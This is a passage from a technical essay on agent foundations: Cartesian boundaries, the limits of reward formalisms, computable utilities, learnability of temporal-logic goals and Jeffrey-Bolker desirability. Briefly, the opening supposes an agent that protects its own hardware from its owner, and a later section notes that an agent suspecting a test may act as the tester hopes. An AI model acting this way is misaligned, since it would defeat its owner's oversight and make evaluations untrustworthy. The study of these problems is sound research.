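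All of this depends on the Cartesian boundary, which an embedded agent may discover to be fictional. If the agent comes to see itself as the whole universe, its decision rule becomes a fact about the universe, and a utility function over rules becomes one over states of the environment. A vault agent that valued the output GUARD might start to value a certain pattern of charge in its own hardware. It would then have a motive to protect that hardware from its owner, which the design was supposed to prevent. It might also come to see "become a different type of agent" as one of its actions. According to the essay, such an agent would probably keep its abilities, just as people went on acting after they learned that they were made of atoms, but it could lose the safety properties.

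Designers can build a version of the boundary between agent and environment into a real system. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents based on language models as a learned core connected to an engineered runtime through a symbolic interface. The core emits text, which the runtime turns into tool calls or runs as code. The designer can therefore score the text itself and inspect it before the runtime acts on it. But the core and the runtime both run on physical machines, so a capable enough agent could still affect those machines.

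### What rewards cannot express

The usual way to specify a ranking of policies in reinforcement learning is a Markov reward, which gives a number to each transition from a state, through an action, to the next state. A policy's score is the expected sum of these numbers, with later ones discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares Markov rewards with 16 other ways of specifying an objective. For every pair, it proves whether one method can express all the rankings of policies that the other can, in every finite environment.

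One of their examples has two states and two actions. To put it in everyday terms, imagine a robot that moves back and forth between two rooms, starts in either with equal probability, and paints each room red or blue when it visits. The owner wants the rooms to be different colours and doesn't care which is which. Write RB for the policy that paints room 1 red and room 2 blue, and so on. The robot is equally likely to be in either room at every step, so with a Markov reward $R$ the score of RB is

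$$J(\mathrm{RB})=\frac{R(1,\text{red})+R(2,\text{blue})}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

To rank RB above RR, a Markov reward must give more for blue than for red in room 2, but to rank BR above BB it must give more for red than for blue in that same room. No Markov reward can do both, so none can express the owner's ranking.

One solution is to use a reward machine, which switches between reward functions depending on what has happened so far. It can solve this problem by storing the last colour and rewarding a change. Another solution is to take the absolute value of the policy's score. If red in room 1 and blue in room 2 each earn −1, and the other two choices earn 1, then RB and BR both score $1/(1-\gamma)$, while RR and BB score 0.

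Markov rewards also can't express a ranking that changes abruptly when the policy changes slightly. Suppose a policy has a probability $\alpha$ of permanently losing the diamond at each step. An owner might rank $\alpha=0$ first and every other value equally last. With a reward of 1 for each step that begins with the diamond in place and $\gamma=0.99$, a policy with $\alpha=0$ scores 100 and one with $\alpha=0.0001$ scores about 99, because a small change in the policy can only change the score a little. In linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "the diamond is never lost", the first policy scores 1 and the second 0, since a policy with any positive $\alpha$ is certain to lose the diamond eventually over an infinite run. Few owners would want this ranking, because it treats a policy that will probably keep the diamond for thousands of steps as no better than one that loses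 it at once.

A utility function over complete trajectories (infinite sequences of states and actions) can express both of these rankings. It can't express a threshold. Suppose an owner is satisfied with any plan that keeps the diamond safe with a probability of at least 0.85, so that plans with 0.9 and 0.95 are equally good and PHOTO, with 0.5, is worse. If $x$ is the utility of keeping the diamond and $y$ the utility of losing it, the first requirement is

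$$0.9x+0.1y=0.95x+0.05y$$

which holds only if $x=y$, and then PHOTO is just as good. A function that scores policies directly can express this ranking. It can even distinguish two policies that differ only in states they never reach, like the vault agent's rule for an alarm that never rings.

Subramani and colleagues question whether such rankings are reasonable. If only finitely many trajectories are possible and policies matter only for the trajectories they produce, any ranking that a utility over trajectories can't express must violate one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Someone who accepts those conditions therefore has little reason to want a more expressive kind of utility. They would have a reason if they cared what an agent would have done in an emergency that never came, because policies would then matter for more than the trajectories they produce.

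The most expressive methods are also very demanding. One combines many reward functions, and the proof of its full expressive power uses one for every possible transition. With 100 states and 10 actions, that makes 100 · 10 · 100 = 100,000 reward functions. Another encodes a whole trajectory in a single number, which requires $\gamma$ to be below one divided by the number of transitions, here 0.00001. Each step then takes up five more decimal places, so a computer that stores 16 digits could keep track of about three steps. Subramani and colleagues did not study how hard each method is to optimize, but they suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable in general, and some policy objectives cannot be computed at all. Their results cover only policies that depend on the current state alone. They found no overall winner among the more practical methods, because reward machines, temporal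 logic and long-run average reward can each express rankings that the other two can't.

### Telling which type an agent has

Behaviour is weak evidence about what an agent values, because it is easy to build a different utility function that produces the same behaviour. Take a structural agent whose best rule is $\mathit{decide}^*$, and define

$$U(i,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\mathit{decide}^*(i)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

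An agent that maximizes this $U$ at each step values single actions given its internal state, and it takes exactly the same actions as the structural agent. The construction also works in reverse.

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* describes Alice, whose refusal to enter a perfect simulation fits a utility function over observations. She also refuses drugs that would make her happy. This may be because she cares about the real world, or because she cares only about her internal states and intensely dislikes the state of having decided to take drugs. If she would die to save someone she loves, perhaps she gives enormous utility to the action of saving them when she believes they are in danger.

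Dewey made the most general claim of this kind, that any agent can be written as an observation-utility maximizer, his name for an agent that maximizes a utility function over its history. For any agent, we can define a function that gives a history a utility of 1 if every action in it is the one the agent would have taken, and 0 otherwise. Maximizing this function reproduces the agent. Dewey concluded that these maximizers have no characteristic behaviour, because they include every agent.

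In an online discussion, one critic compared this construction to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. To calculate the utility of an action, one first has to run the original agent and see what it does, so the utility plays no part in the choice. A defender replied that the new agent does assign utilities and pick the action with the highest, which is all the proof requires. The defender is right about the proof, but the critic's objection matters in practice, because an owner can't use such a function to predict what the agent will do in a new situation without running the agent.

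In a few cases, an agent's behaviour does rule out some utility functions. If the world consists of one switch and the agent flips it at every step, the agent can't be maximizing a utility function that values "on" and "off" differently, since it would leave the switch in the better position. An agent that takes different actions at different times can't be ranking actions alone. Both arguments assume that no two outcomes are tied because, as a reader pointed out, a utility function that is zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal.

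The essay chooses the simplest description, by analogy with computer science. Any nondeterministic finite automaton (a simple machine that may have several possible next states) has a deterministic equivalent, often with exponentially more states. People can call a machine nondeterministic if that description is shorter. Likewise, Alice counts as valuing the world because that explains her choices without special exceptions for simulators and drugs.

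The simplicity criterion fails on a thermostat because describing it as valuing a sensor reading and describing it as valuing an internal state are equally simple, since each reading corresponds to exactly one internal state. Describing it as wanting to heat when cold and cool when hot is more strained. The tie is harmless in a thermostat, but according to the essay, nobody yet knows the right measure of simplicity.

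Behaviour is better evidence of what an agent believes than of what it prefers. Richens, Everitt and Abel, in *General agents need world models*, prove that any agent able to generalize to goals that take many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be extracted from the agent's policy. *World Models in Pieces* uses an agent's behaviour on specially designed tasks to certify which parts of the world the agent models accurately. These methods give the agent goals and test how well it pursues them, so they can show that it knows what PHOTO does, but not whether it would choose PHOTO on its own.

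Training doesn't settle the question either. From outside, rewarding an agent for decision rules that take approved actions looks the same as rewarding it for creating environments in which its actions get approval. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* suggests rewarding the agent for how it reasons as well as what it does, which would require much better tools for looking inside it.

A more practical test is to change what the agent believes and see how its behaviour changes, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3 and its grader. The owner of the vault could convince her agent that the camera will show a stored picture of the diamond whatever happens. An agent that values the image then has no reason to guard, while one that values the diamond still does. An agent that values the output GUARD would also keep guarding. To tell these last two apart, she could convince the agent that guarding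 attracts thieves, which should make it stop if it values the diamond. Both tests depend on the agent believing her, and an agent that suspects a test may behave as she hopes.

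## Checking that the agent can compute and optimize the utility

Suppose the owner of the vault installs a perfectly reliable sensor that reports each night whether the diamond is there, and asks her agent to keep it there forever. Her utility function gives 1 to an infinite history in which the diamond is reported present every night and 0 to any other. The function is clear, but no program can calculate it, because even after a thousand good reports a program can't print 1 when the diamond may disappear the next night.

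How much it matters whether the agent can compute its utility depends on what the agent has to do. It can sometimes find the best policy for a utility it can't compute. Some utilities have no best policy, and even when one exists, the agent may be unable to estimate a given policy's value or to learn a good policy from limited experience.

### Computing a utility on infinite histories

A program can't read an infinite history all at once, so the usual definition lets it read one symbol at a time. The program also receives a whole number $n$ and must print a fraction within $2^{-n}$ of the history's utility, then stop. A utility function is computable if a single program can do this for every history and every $n$.

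A program that stops has read only a finite part of the history, so it would print the same fraction for any other history that begins the same way. Since the fraction is within $2^{-n}$ of the utilities of both histories, those utilities differ by at most $2\cdot 2^{-n}$. A long enough beginning of the history therefore determines a computable utility to any desired accuracy, which means the utility is continuous.

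If only finitely many symbols are possible at each step, one length of beginning is enough for all histories. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, use this form of the definition. For any accuracy $\epsilon$ there is a horizon $H$ such that

$$|u(w)-u(w')|\le\epsilon$$

whenever the histories $w$ and $w'$ agree for their first $H$ steps. If $u$ is computable, a program can also calculate $H$ from $\epsilon$. Take rewards between 0 and 1 with a discount factor of 0.99, so that the total is at most 100. Everything after the first $H$ steps adds at most $0.99^H/(1-0.99)$, which is below 0.01 once $H$ reaches 917. A program that has read 917 steps knows the total to within 0.01.

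Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* describes a simple preference that isn't continuous. An agent may press a button on any day. It gets 10 if it ever presses the button and −10 if it never does. We can write a history as a string of 0s with a 1 on the day of the press. A program that reads a 1 can print 10 and stop. But if we give it the history that is all 0s and ask for an answer within 1 of the true utility, it has to stop at some point, say after a million 0s, and print a number between −11 and −9. It will then print the same number for a history with a million 0s followed by a 1, even though that history is worth 10.

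Continuity alone doesn't make a utility computable. Suppose an agent gets $2^{-n}$ for outputting a 1 at step $n$ if the $n$th program in a list of all computer programs eventually halts. The first ten steps determine this utility to within $2^{-10}$. But a program that computed it could be used to tell which programs halt, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do that.

A designer can make the button preference computable by changing it. She could set a deadline of a thousand days, or make a press on day $t$ worth $20\cdot 0.99^t-10$, so that a very late press is worth hardly more than never pressing. The original agent doesn't care when it presses, but discounting makes it prefer to press immediately, which could be bad if the designer wants it to check something first.

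Demski thinks the original preference may be legitimate and would drop the requirement that utilities be computable. An agent could instead estimate the probability that it will ever press the button and update the estimate each day. In a review of the essay, Vanessa Kosoy doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utilities and would prefer to understand the computable ones first.

### Whether a best policy exists

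The button preference has many best policies, since pressing on any fixed day earns the full 10. Wyeth and Hutter give an example with no best policy. At each step, an agent can wait or act. Its only reward is $1-1/t$, where $t$ is the step at which it first acts. Acting at step 2 earns 0.5, and acting at step 10 earns 0.9. Acting one step later would always earn more, but if the agent keeps waiting forever for this reason, it gets 0.

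The utility is discontinuous at the history in which the agent waits forever. As the agent acts later and later, its history matches that one for longer and its utility approaches 1, but waiting forever is worth 0. Wyeth and Hutter show that a continuous utility always has a best policy if the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations.

If the utility is continuous, some policy attains the highest value that policies can approach. To see why, we can start with a sequence of policies whose values approach it. There are only finitely many possible first actions, so infinitely many policies in the sequence share one. Infinitely many of those also respond in the same way to every possible first observation, and so on. The shared choices make up a single policy, which agrees with policies in the sequence for as many steps as we like. Because the utility is continuous, the value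 of this policy must equal the limit of theirs. In the example above, the same construction gives the policy of waiting forever, but the last step fails because the utility is not continuous.

Wyeth and Hutter's extension of AIXI therefore requires a continuous utility function. The agent still maximizes expected utility over AIXI's weighted mixture of possible worlds, but its utility function can score finite histories as well as infinite ones.

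A real agent usually doesn't need an exact optimum. In the waiting example, it could decide at the start to accept anything within 0.01 of the limit, and then act at step 100. It needs a rule like this because an agent that only checks whether one more step would help will wait for as long as it runs.

### Approximating the value of a policy

An agent can know that a best policy exists without knowing which one it is. To find it, the agent has to compare the values of policies, and for AIXI-like agents the theory provides only a way to approximate these values from below. A program prints rising lower bounds that converge to a policy's value, but it never shows how close they are. Suppose that after an hour the bounds are 0.7 for GUARD and 0.4 for PHOTO. The agent still can't tell which policy is better, because PHOTO's bound might rise above GUARD's.

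Kosoy gives an example in which a one-sided approximation is the best any program can do. Someone picks a random program by flipping coins, and the button gets pressed at step $n$ if that program halts after $n$ steps. A computer can simulate this world for any number of steps, but the probability that the button is ever pressed is Chaitin's constant, which is uncomputable. Running more programs for longer gives lower bounds that converge to this probability, but no program can produce upper bounds that converge to it.

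Wyeth and Hutter prove that the value of a policy can be approximated from below under three main conditions. The utility must be continuous and never negative. Programs must be able to approximate both the utility and the probabilities of histories from below. The agent must treat missing probability in a particular, pessimistic way. Under the same conditions, a program can approximate the value of the best policy from below by working through all deterministic policies and keeping the highest bound so far.

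The theorem is about idealized agents. Its program may run forever, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that AIXI itself can't be approximated from below. Wyeth and Hutter also note that the theorem doesn't directly improve on what was known about approximating AIXI, because earlier work needed only the weaker property that a series of guesses eventually settles, with no sign of when it has.

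### Missing probability as death or as ignorance

Probability goes missing because some of the programs in AIXI's mixture print a few observations and then run forever without printing another. No algorithm can find and remove them all. The probabilities of the possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1. After a history $x$, the missing amount is

$$L(x)=\nu(x)-\sum_a\nu(xa)$$

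where $\nu(x)$ is the probability that the history begins with $x$, and $a$ runs over the possible next symbols.

One interpretation of the missing probability $L(x)$ is that the agent dies with that probability after the history $x$. The designer then has to assign utilities to histories that end. Another interpretation is that the agent doesn't know what happens next. Its beliefs then form a set of probability distributions, each spreading the missing probability differently over possible continuations. Wyeth and Hutter value a policy with the Choquet integral, which here is the policy's lowest expected utility over that set.

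The two interpretations agree if rewards are never negative and a reward of 0 is always possible, because the worst continuation is then a reward of 0 forever, which adds as little as death does. They disagree in an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous". The agent has two actions. The safe one pays 1 at each step and the risky one pays 2, but each risky action has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before it pays. A reward at step $t$ counts for $2^{-t}$. If missing probability means death, the policies of always playing safe and always taking the risk are worth

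$$\text{safe: }\sum_{t\ge1}2^{-t}\cdot 1=1\qquad\text{risky: }\sum_{t\ge1}2^{-t}\cdot2^{-t}\cdot2=\tfrac23$$

so the agent plays safe.

If missing probability means ignorance, the agent assumes the worst possible continuation. The only rewards in this environment are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every later step. Wyeth and Hutter note that this makes the risky policy worth more than 2/3. Its exact value is 4/3, so the agent now takes the risk. The agent counts on a reward of at least 1 at every step, which is worth 1 in total, and gets an extra 1 at step $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$, which adds $\sum_t 4^{-t}=1/3$.

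Subtracting 2 from every reward makes the difference clearer:

| Interpretation of missing probability | Rewards | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, worst case | 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Death | −1 and 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Ignorance, worst case | −1 and 0 | −1 | −2/3 |

Under the ignorance interpretation, the subtraction lowers both values by 2 and does not change the choice. Under the death interpretation, it reverses the choice, because a history that ends early avoids some of the subtractions. An agent whose rewards are all negative would prefer to die as soon as possible, and Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work that found this behaviour in AIXI-like agents.

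They know of no strong argument that missing probability tracks a real chance of death, and they concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. Engineers can avoid the issue by building a predictor whose probabilities always add up to 1. But they still have to decide what a history is worth if it ends early, since someone may switch the agent off.

### Utilities without a limit

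If an agent can receive only finitely many different observations at each step, a continuous utility is bounded. This is because, for some n, the first n steps determine the utility to within 1, and those steps can go only finitely many ways. Without this restriction, a continuous utility can be unbounded, and de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proved that expected utility is then undefined for agents like AIXI.

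His proof has three main assumptions. The utility depends only on what the agent perceives. The agent gives every computable world a probability above zero, and a program can calculate a positive lower bound on that probability from the world's description. Finally, given any number, a program can find a finite series of perceptions that guarantees a utility above it. The utility itself needn't be computable.

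An unbounded utility may have no finite expected value, because short descriptions can specify enormous numbers. Suppose it takes 100 extra bits to describe a world that will show the agent $10^{10^{10}}$ diamonds. The extra bits divide the world's probability by about $10^{30}$ but multiply the payoff by vastly more. To prove the general result, de Blanc considers the largest number that any of the first $j$ programs on a list prints. For any function that a program can calculate, this number exceeds the function's value at infinitely many $j$. One such function limits how fast the probabilities shrink, so infinitely many worlds each add at least 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore either infinite or undefined. If the utility is also unbounded below in the same way, the expected utility is undefined.

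More evidence doesn't help, because some of these worlds match everything the agent has seen so far and produce their diamonds later. They produce them whatever the agent does, so every policy has the same problem and the agent has no basis for choosing between policies. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) had already proved, in a simpler setting, that a computable utility has well-defined expectations exactly when it is bounded.

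De Blanc suggests four ways to avoid this problem. The designer could define utility over something other than perceptions, though a similar proof may apply there. She could use an uncomputable utility function, since some of these are unbounded but still have finite expectations. She could have the agent consider fewer worlds. Finally, she could use a bounded utility function, which he says may be the simplest option.

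Real agents consider far fewer worlds than AIXI, so their expected utilities are usually finite, but far-fetched possibilities can still determine their decisions. If utility is the number of diamonds, a one in $10^{30}$ chance of getting $10^{40}$ diamonds adds $10^{10}$ to expected utility, and an agent might abandon the vault to pursue it. If utility lies between 0 and 1, the same possibility can add at most $10^{-30}$.

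### A policy objective that no algorithm can evaluate

Preferences over policies can also fail because no algorithm can compute them. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) study objectives that score policies by what they let an agent find out. They consider a world with a hidden bit and two actions. WAIT always shows a 0, and REVEAL shows the bit. A sensible score should rank revealing the bit at the start above waiting forever. It should also rank one policy at least as high as another if the first policy's records can, given enough time, reproduce whatever the second's would have contained. They prove that no algorithm can calculate such a score for every computable policy.

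For any program $e$, they define a policy $\pi_e$. At step $t$, the policy runs $e$ for $t$ steps. If $e$ has halted and the policy hasn't yet revealed the bit, it reveals it. Otherwise it waits. Each decision takes finite time. If $e$ never halts, $\pi_e$ waits forever. If $e$ halts, $\pi_e$ eventually reveals the bit, and it scores the same as revealing it at the start because the comparison ignores delays.

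If these two scores are 0 and 1, an algorithm that could calculate the score of $\pi_e$ to within 1/4 for every $e$ would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

As with the button, the utility depends on whether an event ever happens. A computable utility over histories avoids this problem. If the world and the policy are also computable, a program can find the horizon $H$, list every history of that length, and average their utilities.

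The proof rules out only an algorithm that works for all computable policies. Viteri and colleagues point out that one might still exist for a restricted class, and that it may be possible to approximate some objectives from below. Choosing a policy is also easy in their example, since the agent should obviously reveal the bit immediately. A real agent compares a limited number of policies and rarely has to consider one that depends on a program whose behavior is unknown. But it may well consider a policy that waits for the result of a long calculation, and running the calculation may then be the only way to find out what the policy does.

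### Learning from limited experience

So far the agent has known the probabilities of its possible worlds. In reinforcement learning it has to learn how its environment works by trying actions. Researchers call a goal PAC-learnable, for "probably approximately correct", if an algorithm can take any error $\epsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$ the user chooses and, with probability at least $1-\delta$, find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best. The algorithm has to guarantee this in advance, so the number of trials may depend on $\epsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the environment's transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know.

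*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) applies this standard to goals written in linear temporal logic. It proves that such a goal is PAC-learnable if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether the agent has met it. "The diamond is in the vault tonight and tomorrow" meets this condition, but "the diamond is always in the vault" and "the agent eventually presses the button" don't.

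Their counterexample fits the vault well. The agent has two switches. One arms an alarm permanently and the other breaks it permanently, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Each flip works with probability $p$ and otherwise does nothing. The goal is that the alarm eventually gets armed. An agent that keeps flipping the right switch is certain to succeed, and one that keeps flipping the wrong switch is certain to fail. Until a flip works, the agent can only guess. The probability that at least one of $N$ flips works is

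$$1-(1-p)^N$$

A 95% chance of finding out takes about 3,000 flips if $p$ is 0.001, and about 3 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since $p$ could be smaller still, no fixed number of flips guarantees any particular chance of finding out.

Discounting removes the difficulty by making slow success nearly worthless. Suppose arming the alarm at step $t$ is worth $0.99^t$ and $p$ is one in a million. Even the right switch is then worth only about 0.0001, because the alarm will probably take a very long time to arm, so an agent that picks the wrong switch loses almost nothing. The agent can learn this goal from a fixed number of trials because the switches have nearly the same value in the cases that are hard to learn. But the owner may well care which switch the agent picks if she expects to use the vault for decades.

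In their 2023 paper, Yang and colleagues proved that every continuous goal is PAC-learnable, counting only the trials needed and not the computation, if the learner can look up the goal's value for any history. If the goal is computable, the learner can also do all the calculations. Their algorithm first finds a horizon $H$ long enough that the first $H$ steps nearly determine the goal's value. It then treats each history of length $H$ as a separate state, gives the whole reward at the last step, and runs an existing learning algorithm on the resulting problem. Computability is sufficient but not necessary for PAC-learnability, although Yang and colleagues conjecture that most of the goals already known to be PAC-learnable are computable.

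These learning theorems are about ordinary algorithms with finite data, so the negative one applies to real agents too. But they assume an easier setting than an embedded agent faces, because the agent sees the complete state of its environment and can return to the starting state at any time. An embedded agent can't restart the world, and the first flip that has any effect may permanently break the alarm.

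### Learning with extra information

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) shows that an agent can learn a nearly optimal policy for goals that use terms such as "always" and "eventually" if it knows its environment's recurrence time. Any run of a finite environment under a fixed policy eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves. The recurrence time is how long it takes, with high probability, to visit every state in such a group twice. The number of samples the agent needs grows only polynomially with this time.

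If the agent knows only the smallest transition probability $p_{\min}$, it can calculate an upper bound on the recurrence time $T$ of an environment with $|S|$ states:

$$T\le 2|S|\,\frac{\log(\epsilon/2)}{\log(1-p_{\min}^{|S|})}$$

With ten states, $p_{\min}=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the bound is about 600 billion steps. The true time may be far shorter, but the agent can't know that from $p_{\min}$ alone.

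*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) considers goals such as repeatedly servicing a set of locations while regularly returning to a charging station. For these goals, knowing a limit on how long the agent takes to settle into its long-run behaviour isn't enough to give any guarantee from finite data. A guarantee becomes possible if a lower bound on certain transition probabilities is also known.

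Researchers can also require only that the agent's policies become optimal in the long run, without a guarantee after a fixed number of trials. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (Le et al., 2024) showed that this is possible for all temporal-logic goals by translating them into long-run average rewards. The translation needs memory because a reward given only once adds nothing to an infinite average. For example, if a car has to visit a petrol station exactly once and is rewarded only at the visit, a car that never visits can get the same average reward as one that visits once. A reward machine solves this by counting the visits and rewarding the car at every step for which the count is exactly one.

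In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) have the agent guess the missing information. They study reachability goals, such as "eventually arm the alarm", in which the agent has to reach a target state. At stage $k$ the agent assumes that no transition has a probability below $2^{-k}$, and it sets its allowed error and its allowed failure probability to $2^{-k}$ as well. If the smallest transition probability is 0.001, the assumption is true from stage 10 onwards. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and from some stage on the agent produces only optimal policies. But neither the agent nor an owner who has to decide when to trust it will know that it has reached that stage.

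Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, prove a similar long-run guarantee without requiring the agent to estimate transition probabilities. They assume that the environment has no region, apart from its final states, where the agent could stay forever. In their proof, the expected time until the run ends replaces the usual discount factor. The assumption rules out endless postponement, so it excludes the original button problem. An environment with such regions can be converted by merging each one into a single state, but someone has to identify the regions first.

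All these results assume finitely many states. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), no known method guarantees that agents learn temporal-logic goals when states and actions are continuous, as positions and motor forces are in most models of a physical robot.

### Running time

If an agent will run for a limited time, its utility can be defined over finite histories. That utility is computable if someone can write the scoring rule as a program that always terminates. If the sets of possible actions and observations are also finite, a best policy always exists. The remaining check is whether the agent can finish the calculation in time.

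The algorithm in Yang and colleagues' 2023 paper shows how large the gap can be between what is learnable in principle and what a computer can run. The paper drops the usual requirement that the number of trials grow only polynomially, in order to find out what is possible at all. With 10 environmental states, 2 actions and the 917-step horizon from the discounting example, treating every history as a separate state gives about $20^{917}$ states. That number has 1,194 digits, so no physical computer could run the algorithm, even though the goal is PAC-learnable by it.

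The same goal is easy if the agent uses its structure. When the reward at each step depends only on the current state and action, an ordinary learning algorithm can store one estimate for each state-action pair, 20 in all. A reward machine with three internal states raises this to 60. Chang and Bansal's algorithm for reachability goals stores one estimate and one counter per state-action pair, so it needs about 20,000 numbers in an environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions. A full table of transition probabilities would have 10 million entries. On standard benchmarks, a version of the algorithm also needed orders of magnitude fewer samples than the best earlier method, which estimates those probabilities.

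## Doing without an explicit utility function

An agent that wants to press a button at some point can't compute its utility, because no finite run of days without a press rules out a later one. It can still estimate how likely a press is and revise that estimate every day. Abram Demski argues that estimates like this are all an agent needs. For each proposition it can think about, the agent stores how good it expects things to be if the proposition is true. It doesn't derive these numbers from a utility function over complete worlds, and no such function has to exist.

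### Probability and desirability

The idea comes from Richard Jeffrey, who let agents rank propositions, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, who proved the main theorem about such rankings in the 1960s. "I guard the diamond", "a thief comes tonight" and "the diamond survives" are all propositions, and the agent can combine them with "and", "or" and "not". Every proposition has a probability. Every proposition except a contradiction also has a desirability, which is how good the agent expects things to be if it is true. If A and B can't both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by probability:

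$$\mathrm{des}(A\text{ or }B)=\frac{P(A)\,\mathrm{des}(A)+P(B)\,\mathrm{des}(B)}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

Suppose the vault agent thinks it will carry out GUARD with probability 0.8 and PHOTO with probability 0.2. If their desirabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, then "I carry out one of the two plans" has a desirability of 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.82. When it acts, the agent picks the act with the highest desirability, which is GUARD.

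An agent with a utility for every possible world would satisfy this rule automatically, since it would get the desirability of a proposition by averaging over the worlds in which it is true. Bolker (1998) gives this as the canonical example in *The Logic of Decision*. But the rule also makes sense without the worlds, in which case it requires only that the agent's numbers for broad and narrow propositions be consistent with each other.

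Some philosophers object to the probabilities this theory assigns to the agent's own acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* cite Isaac Levi's objection that nobody can make sense of these probabilities, and replies by James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz that they are meaningful and that deliberation often needs them.

Bolker's theorem starts from a ranking of propositions and recovers both sets of numbers. The ranking has to meet four conditions:

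- It is complete and transitive.
- If A and B are exclusive and A ranks higher, "A or B" ranks between them.
- It passes a test of equal probability, called impartiality. Suppose A and B are exclusive and equally good, and C excludes both and is better. If "A or C" is as good as "B or C", A and B must be equally probable, because the more probable one would dilute C more. Every other such C has to give the same result.
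- It is continuous. If a series of more and more specific propositions closes in on A, their places in the ranking close in on A's place.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can divide every proposition into more specific ones without end. This removes complete worlds from the theory but requires infinitely many propositions, and an embedded agent can store only some of them.

Even a ranking that meets all the conditions leaves the numbers partly open. Take an agent that gives the diamond an even chance of staying in the vault, and set the scale so that the desirability of a proposition that is certainly true is 0. For any constant $c$ close enough to 0, the following numbers produce exactly the same ranking:

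$$P'(A)=P(A)\,(1+c\,\mathrm{des}(A))\qquad \mathrm{des}'(A)=\frac{\mathrm{des}(A)}{1+c\,\mathrm{des}(A)}$$

With $c=0.5$, the two descriptions of the agent are:

| | P(stays) | des(stays) | P(gone) | des(gone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First description | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Second description | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.25 | −2 |

In the first description the agent thinks a loss is as likely as not. In the second it thinks a loss is unlikely but minds it three times as much as it enjoys success. An owner who knew the agent's entire ranking couldn't tell which description was right. Steele and Stefánsson (2020) point out that an agent's preferences don't determine a single probability function, so they don't always determine which of two propositions is more probable. The ambiguity goes away if desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, but unbounded utilities lead to the infinite expectations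 that de Blanc found.

Demski doesn't mind the ambiguity. In *Probability is real and value is complex*, he argues that the division between belief and preference is somewhat ambiguous in real situations, and that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory hides this by taking the agent's probabilities as given.

### Against utilities of physical worlds

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* argues against a view Demski calls reductive utility. On this view, the possible worlds are more or less the possible physical configurations of the universe, and the agent's preferences are a computable function that assigns each world a number. Demski later acknowledged that he had bundled three separate points together and that most of the ideas were Jeffrey's.

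One of his complaints is that if the worlds consist of quarks and the agent cares about beauty and consciousness, the utility function has to include a beauty detector and a consciousness detector that work on quarks. An agent that starts from propositions doesn't need these detectors. It infers both tables and quarks from experience, and can value a table without knowing what it is made of. When it learns about quarks, it adds new propositions and keeps the old ones.

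Demski also doubts that agents ever imagine a world completely, since they could always add another fact to the description. He finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function even approximately, but easy to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

A reader objected that people do seem to think about outcomes, imagining what might happen, judging how likely and how good each possibility is, and combining the answers. Demski replied that his agent can do this too. It can split a proposition into cases, estimate each one and combine the estimates with the averaging rule, and it can stop splitting at any point.

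His remaining complaint is about computability. Suppose the agent with the button, which gets 10 for ever pressing it and −10 for never doing so, starts out thinking that it will press on day $t$ with probability $2^{-(t+1)}$, for $t=1,2,3$ and so on. These probabilities add up to 1/2, which leaves 1/2 for never pressing. After $n$ days without a press, the remaining days have a total probability of $2^{-(n+1)}$, so

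$$P(\text{ever}\mid\text{no press in } n\text{ days})=\frac{2^{-(n+1)}}{2^{-(n+1)}+\tfrac12}=\frac{1}{1+2^n}$$

and expected utility is 20 times this probability, minus 10.

| Days without a press | Chance of ever pressing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.33 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.78 |

The agent can compute every entry, although no program can compute the utility of a complete history. The entries satisfy the averaging rule. At the start, the agent expects to press on day 1 with probability 1/4, and 1/4 · 10 + 3/4 · (−3.33) = 0, which is the first entry. The preference also satisfies Bolker's continuity condition, because the value of "no press so far" falls towards −10, the value of "no press ever".

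Demski admits that an agent in this example would press the button on the first day, because a press is worth 10 and everything else is worth less. So although the table shows how an agent can update a preference it can't compute, that preference doesn't make it hard for the agent to decide what to do.

### Kosoy's objections

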